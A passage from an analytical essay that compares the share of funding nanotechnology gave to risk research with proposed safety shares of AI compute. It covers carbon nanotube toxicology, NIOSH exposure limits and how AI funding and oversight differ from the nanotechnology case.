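The company could advertise 15% and a critic could complain of 1%, and neither would have made an arithmetical mistake.

### The targets people have proposed

OpenAI made the best-known promise in July 2023, when it said it would devote 20% of the computing power it had secured to date, over the next four years, to a new team working on how to control AI systems much smarter than people. Because the pledge covered only computing power secured to date, it was for a fixed amount, which would be just 2% of OpenAI's total if that total grew tenfold. In May 2024 the team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left the company, and Leike wrote that the team had been struggling for computing power. OpenAI dissolved the team.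 *Fortune* reported that month, citing people familiar with the team's work, that the team had never received the promised 20%.

In an October 2023 paper, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and other prominent researchers called on large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. A version appeared in *Science* the following May. Anthropic's 6% in July 2026 was less than a fifth of that level. The comparison is loose, since Anthropic measured computing power and used a narrower definition, but a broader definition would have to raise the figure more than fivefold to close the gap.

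The proposals of 2026 mostly concern computing power. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) suggested in *How to pace the US frontier* that the US government could require companies to use, for example, at least 70% of their computing power for outside customers and at least 25% for safety, which would leave at most 5% for everything else. This is far stricter than requiring 25% of a research budget, because safety would get at least five-sixths of the computing power not used for outside customers.

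Lifland and colleagues also proposed that auditors check whether the company had published all the code and results from that 25% of its computing power, with limited exceptions, so that they would not have to decide which projects counted as safety research. A company could still use the computing power for capabilities research, but it would be giving the results to its competitors. Some safety research is dangerous to publish, such as a detailed method for getting past a model's safeguards, and the exceptions would have to be wide enough to cover it. The group called its ideas tentative and had spent about a week on them.

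By November, Larsen and Dean were proposing a cap on capabilities research instead of a minimum for safety. They roughly estimated that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion (AI rapidly improving itself) by a year.

The percentages are weakly supported. The forum post *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points* (ptd, 2026) asks companies to commit 25% of their compute to safety once their models reach a set score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of ability. Like Maynard's ten percent, the 25% is a rule of thumb. It comes from nuclear power, where safety often accounts for 20% to 30% of a plant's capital cost at the lower end.

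The economist Gan (2026) modeled the effect of additional safety research in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*. In the model, a company divides its computing power among capabilities research, safety research and customers, and safety research builds up knowledge that makes later catastrophes less likely. Taking computing power from customers and using more of it for safety early on cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the starting risk is lower. Among the rules Gan tested, the best one that also took computing power from capabilities research lowered the probability by at most one more percentage point. These results depend on Gan's assumption about how much risk a given amount of safety research removes.

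## Whether the nanotechnology case supports the argument about AI

### Who has compared the two technologies

In 2023 Maynard and Sean Dudley argued in The Conversation that people working on AI were ignoring what nanotechnology had taught about consultation. Nanotechnology had faced protests, fears for jobs and a bombing campaign against its researchers. In their view, it overcame these because its leaders talked to campaigners, social scientists and the public as well as to specialists, which led to shared standards and partnerships. They wrote that the White House and the Senate were consulting mostly company executives and technical experts about AI. They did not mention what share of the money went to risk research.

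The omission is surprising because Maynard had asked Congress for a 10% share for risk research. In July 2008 he said of getting nanotechnology right that "we are not there yet," but a heading in the 2023 article reads "How nanotech got it right." Between those dates, the risk share peaked at 7.4%. If nanotechnology did get it right, either it needed less than 10% or the share mattered less than he once thought. Maynard was also assessing work he had helped to lead.

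His most direct comments on AI safety funding are older. In *Balancing the Risks of Future Technologies with Andrew Maynard and Jack Stilgoe* (2017), a podcast from the Future of Life Institute, a group concerned with threats to human survival, he called himself something of a cynic about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He saw no sense in spending "millions upon millions of dollars" on that hypothetical problem at the expense of nearer ones, such as biased algorithms, though he wanted early action to make the distant dangers less likely. He objected to how the money might be divided and gave no view on the total. AI has advanced a great deal since then, so his view may have changed.

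Stilgoe, who studies science policy at University College London, said that scientists assessing a risk tend to frame it so that the solution is technical. For superintelligence, he said, the proposed answer was usually "more AI not less AI." If he is right, a bigger research budget could crowd out political decisions about whether to build a system at all.

Writers have compared the two fields on other grounds. In 2021, Klaessig examined how well regulators could handle each technology's claims, using driverless cars as the example for AI. The essay *Nanotechnology was the AI of the 2000s. What can we learn?* is about hype and patient funding. If anyone has published a comparison of the two funding shares, it is not well known.

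The scholars who know the nanotechnology case best have mostly not used the NNI's budget history to argue about AI safety. One likely reason is that the argument draws on two separate literatures, whose researchers had little contact. *A conversation with Miles Brundage* (Beckstead 2014) records the impressions of a doctoral student who knew both groups. Brundage guessed that most scholars of responsible innovation, the field that studied nanotechnology's governance, had never heard of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute or lumped it in with other futurists. He also thought they were not very interested in extinction risks from AI.

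### The argument in steps

The argument goes roughly like this:

1. Spending on a new technology runs ahead of spending on its risks.
2. Outside critics measure the gap and publish it.
3. The resulting pressure narrows the gap.
4. AI has a similar gap, so critics should measure it and press companies and governments to narrow it.

In both fields, spending on development has outpaced spending on risk research. The official figure for risk research was 2.8% of the NNI's budget in 2006, and recent estimates put safety's share of AI research between about 3% and about 8%. A small share may still be enough. Toxicologists cannot test a material until somebody has made it, so some delay is normal. One hazard test may also cover dozens of products. To show that the gap is a shortfall, a critic has to identify an important question that went unanswered for lack of money.

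Critics have also measured AI's gap, but with less information. According to Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research*, a Georgetown University group found that 5% of 172,621 AI papers by American authors from 2017 to 2021 were about safety. The closest equivalent of PEN's work is the Federation of American Scientists' *Trust Issues*, which sorted the National Science Foundation's AI funding by subject. About 6% a year went to robustness (making systems work reliably on unusual or hostile inputs) and about 2% each to interpretability and fairness, while privacy rose from 0.1% to about 5%. With privacy at 5%, the four add up to about 15% if no grant falls into two groups. Nearly half of that is fairness and privacy, which a narrow definition of AI safety would leave out.

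No outsider can check the accounts of the leading AI companies in the way that congressional auditors checked the NNI's.

The claim that pressure narrows the gap is the weakest of the four. The NNI's risk share more than doubled between 2006 and 2013, which fits the timing of the pressure. But part of the rise came from cuts to other research, and by 2024 the share was lower than in 2006, so if the pressure worked, its effect did not last. The agencies may also have been reacting to the science, since alarming results about carbon nanotubes came out while spending was rising. One program in one country is not enough to separate these causes.

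Even if pressure did raise spending on nanotechnology risk research, the AI field should follow the example only if that spending was worthwhile. Carbon nanotubes are the best test of this, because the warning about them was early and specific.

### What researchers found out about nanotubes

Kenneth Donaldson of the University of Edinburgh led the best-known experiment, published in May 2008 with Maynard as a co-author. The team tested whether nanotubes could cause the kind of damage that leads to mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lungs that is closely linked to asbestos. They injected fibers into the abdomens of mice because the lining there reacts much like the lining around the lungs.

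*Mesothelioma* (Jaurand, Renier and Daubriac, 2009) describes the experiment's design. The team tested four samples of multi-walled nanotubes, which consist of several tubes nested inside one another, at a dose of 50 micrograms per mouse. One sample was short, at 1 to 5 micrometers, one was tangled, and two were long, with 24% and 84% of their fibers over 15 micrometers. Other mice received carbon black (a sooty powder), short asbestos or long asbestos. The team checked for damage after 24 hours and after seven days.

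Only the long nanotubes and the long asbestos caused inflammation and granulomas. Immune cells called macrophages clear particles by swallowing them, but these fibers were probably too long to swallow, so they stayed in place and kept the tissue inflamed.

The experiment lasted seven days, far too short for a cancer to appear, and because the fibers were injected, it could not show whether anyone would inhale them. Donaldson acknowledged these limits in the Project on Emerging Nanotechnologies' *Carbon Nanotubes That Look Like Asbestos, Behave Like Asbestos*. Nobody yet knew whether nanotubes would get into the air at work, or whether they could travel from the lungs to the outer lining.

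Experiments that did look for cancer gave mixed results at first. One Japanese group found mesotheliomas in mice, but it had used a cancer-prone strain and a dose of 3 milligrams, 60 times Donaldson's. Another group injected seven rats with nanotubes and reported mesothelioma in six of them within a year, but oddly, none of its seven asbestos-treated rats developed the disease. A third experiment ran for two years and found no mesothelioma in rats at doses of up to 20 milligrams. As *Toxicology of Nanomaterials* points out, the nanotubes in that experiment were under 1 micrometer long, so Donaldson's results would have predicted no mesothelioma.

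Later evidence strengthened the case. In 2009 a North Carolina group showed that nanotubes inhaled by mice reach the place where mesothelioma starts, though it found no cancer there, according to Chemistry World's *Carbon nanotubes found to accumulate in the same region of the lungs*. The review *Use of preclinical models for malignant pleural mesothelioma* reports that long nanotubes injected into the chest cavity caused mesothelioma in 10% to 25% of mice, compared with 9% for asbestos.

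The World Health Organization's cancer agency, IARC (2017), classed one commercial nanotube product, MWCNT-7, as possibly carcinogenic to humans. It judged that there was too little evidence to classify any other nanotubes. Its advisers have since recommended re-evaluating multi-walled nanotubes, but the meetings IARC (2026) has announced through October 2027 are about cannabis smoke and metals.

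The early reassurance about nanotubes of other shapes has held up less well. Donaldson called it good news that short or curly nanotubes did not behave like asbestos, but warned that they might harm the lungs in other ways. *Occupational Exposure to Carbon Nanotubes and Carbon Nanofibres* (Bergamaschi, Garzaro and colleagues, 2021) reports that in a later two-year experiment, tangled nanotubes caused lung cancer, while thick, straight ones did not show the same effect.

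The 2008 experiment complicates an argument about funding shares. British funders paid for it, so it didn't raise the percentage of American nanotechnology funding spent on risk research, which critics were tracking. Maynard also complained that none of the research needs in the federal risk strategy covered the question the experiment answered, although scientists had been raising that question for over a decade. More money for that strategy would therefore not necessarily have funded the experiment.

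### Limits at work, and the workers

The practical result was an exposure limit that employers could use. NIOSH's *Occupational Exposure to Carbon Nanotubes and Nanofibers* (2013) recommended that workers be exposed to no more than 1 microgram per cubic meter of air, averaged over an eight-hour day. The 2010 draft had proposed 7 micrograms, as Occupational Health & Safety (2013) reported, and NIOSH lowered the figure because of the remaining health risk and because measurement had improved. The limit was based on what instruments could measure. NIOSH said at the time that 1 microgram was the lowest concentration anyone could measure accurately, and warned that some risk remained below it.

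NIOSH did the same for other materials. In 2011 it set separate limits for fine and ultrafine titanium dioxide, the first time it had set limits by particle size for a single chemical. NIOSH's *Health Effects of Occupational Exposure to Silver Nanomaterials* (2021) recommended a limit of 0.9 micrograms per cubic meter for nanoscale silver, compared with 10 for silver in general. PEN had complained in 2006 that hardly anyone was studying silver, but by 2021 NIOSH had more than 100 studies in animals or cells to assess. All of these limits are recommendations, so employers are not legally required to follow them.

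Nobody has shown that nanotubes have made a worker seriously ill. Schubauer-Berigan, Dahm and colleagues (2018), in *Association of pulmonary, cardiovascular, and hematologic metrics with carbon nanotube and nanofiber*, examined 108 workers at 12 American sites. Sixteen of the 90 who gave a sputum sample had nanotubes or nanofibers in it, so some workers were breathing them in. Only seven worked in air above the NIOSH limit. Exposure was linked to allergies, resting heart rate and one blood measure, but not to lung function. The team tested many measures and cautioned that these links might not be causal.

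The study has obvious gaps. The companies volunteered for it, and careless ones were probably less likely to. The workers had handled the material for only about four years on average, and mesothelioma takes 30 to 40 years to appear. Someone who first breathed in nanotubes in 2005 might not fall ill until 2035 or 2045.

A case involving other nanomaterials is more troubling. Seven patients who had worked with a polyacrylate spray paint developed fluid and scarring around the lungs, and two died. Doctors later found silica particles 20 nanometers across in the fluid, and a similar mixture caused similar damage in rats, according to *Some pleural effusions labeled as idiopathic could be produced by the inhalation*. But the patients had inhaled the whole paint, so it is hard to know how much of the harm the nanoparticles caused.

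### Exaggerated warnings or useful precautions

After twenty years of warnings, no case of disease caused by nanotubes has been confirmed, so the critics may have exaggerated. Hilary Sutcliffe makes a version of this case in the World Economic Forum's *5 lessons from the past for the Fourth Industrial Revolution*. She quotes a Greenpeace campaigner who regretted worrying about nanotechnology as a whole instead of working out which materials were dangerous, and who said, "We probably lost ten years because of this." Sutcliffe adds that the official cut-off of 100 nanometers is a very poor guide to whether a material is risky.

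This is a fair criticism of how people talked about "nano" in 2005, but it does not make the nanotube warning wrong. That warning was about the nanotubes' shape, and the animal experiments largely confirmed it. Sutcliffe's evidence supports the claim that concern about nanotechnology was misdirected, but not that it was excessive.

The opposite explanation is that precautions worked. NIOSH has published guidance on nanomaterials since 2005 and describes companies and workers using it to reduce exposure. The low readings at the 12 American sites fit this account. But conditions were worse elsewhere. In one group of workers that Bergamaschi and colleagues describe, operators breathed 45 to 57 micrograms per cubic meter and had raised levels of some inflammation markers in their blood. Those exposure figures include coarser dust than the NIOSH limit does.

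Another reason few people have fallen ill is that the industry stayed small and exposed few people, which was not due to critics or regulators. In 2008 forecasters expected nanotube sales to reach $2 billion a year within four to seven years. A decade later Schulte (2018) put the commercial volume of nanotubes and nanofibers at 100 to 3,000 tons, against 9.6 million tons for carbon black. Bergamaschi and colleagues attribute the slow growth to the difficulty of controlling mass production.

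All three explanations probably contain some truth, and it will take another decade or two of health records to tell them apart. The harm from the shortfall that can be documented now is delay. Scientists had raised the asbestos comparison in print by 1998, but American workers did not get a recommended limit until 2013. That was a failure, since a hazard test of this kind was possible much earlier. But it was not a disaster, so the record does not support using nanotechnology to show that neglecting risk research ends in disaster.

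### Where AI differs

The most obvious difference is that the NNI spent public money, while AI is funded mostly by private investors. Congress could question the officials who ran the NNI and send in auditors, but AI companies don't have to answer to outsiders in this way. The NNI has cost a little over $45 billion since 2001, by the highest estimate in the essay on nanotechnology and AI. Private investors put more than six times as much into American AI in 2025 alone, so raising the safety share of government grants would hardly change safety's share of total AI spending.

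Still, public control over the NNI was weaker than it looks, because no agency ever had to meet a target. Spending on risk research rose anyway, perhaps because officials disliked being embarrassed at hearings. Private companies also dislike embarrassment, and a legislature can impose duties on them without first persuading a dozen agencies to rearrange their budgets.

The two fields differ more deeply in their methods. Donaldson's team could check its test against asbestos, using a long form that experimenters knew to be dangerous and a short form they knew to be milder. If the test had failed to distinguish the two, the team would have known it was faulty. AI safety researchers have never seen the kind of catastrophe they are trying to prevent, so they cannot check their tests against a real case in the same way. Some of any extra funding would have to go to inventing the tests, and that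 work might fail.

For years, nanotoxicology researchers disagreed about how to measure exposure, and one group's asbestos controls failed to produce any tumors. Such uncertainty about methods is a good reason to fund exploratory work, as Maynard wanted in 2007, but it makes any particular funding percentage harder to defend because nobody can say how much progress the money would produce.

The size of the possible harm seems to favor spending more on AI, but the same argument can justify almost any budget for almost any imagined disaster, which is close to what worried Maynard in 2017. Nanotubes threaten the people who inhale them, and a factory can install better ventilation once it knows about the danger. A catastrophe caused by AI might leave no chance to correct the mistake. To take an invented number, even a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing eight billion people means an average of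 eight million deaths, far more than nanotubes could plausibly cause.

Nanotechnology had its own imagined disaster, the "gray goo" scenario, in which self-copying machines turn everything on Earth into more of themselves. Brundage told Beckstead that scholars of nanotechnology governance had come to treat the early debate over such machines as a warning against dwelling on the distant future. They concentrated on nanoparticles instead, so the nanotechnology case is a precedent for studying products that already exist.

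Gray goo is a poor guide to AI. The chemist Richard Smalley argued that a machine for placing atoms one by one could not work as described, because its "fingers" would be made of atoms too, making them too fat to fit into the space and too sticky to release the atoms they held. Nobody has built such a machine, whereas advanced AI systems already exist and companies release more capable ones every few months.

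AI companies have a commercial reason to fix some safety problems without outside pressure, because a chatbot that ignores instructions or insults people loses customers. Nanotechnology companies had similar reasons to care about safety, and several lobbied the government to spend more on risk research, which would benefit all of them. This commercial motive is much weaker when the harm falls on strangers or arrives decades later.

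Commercial interest can also encourage companies to stay silent. Maynard said in the podcast that a company will define risk in terms of dangers its product does not have and hide the large ones. Sutcliffe found that businesses removed the word "nano" from their packaging because they feared a backlash, although the labels the EU required on cosmetics from 2013 had no effect on sales.

The hardest objection to answer is that a share of spending doesn't measure the quality of the research. The NNI's percentage counted a dollar spent on a water filter the same as a dollar spent on a toxicity test. An AI company could likewise reach 25% by funding safety research that nobody uses.

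A low share of funding for risk research is still a reasonable cause for alarm, as a very small maintenance budget would be at an airline, and it gives outsiders a place to start asking questions. It is much less useful as a target, and the nanotube case suggests asking for something more specific. The mouse experiment used an existing toxicology method to answer a question scientists had already posed. Maynard's 2006 plan, which listed urgent tasks and named an agency to lead each one, was closer to that kind of specific request than the 10% he asked for a year later.
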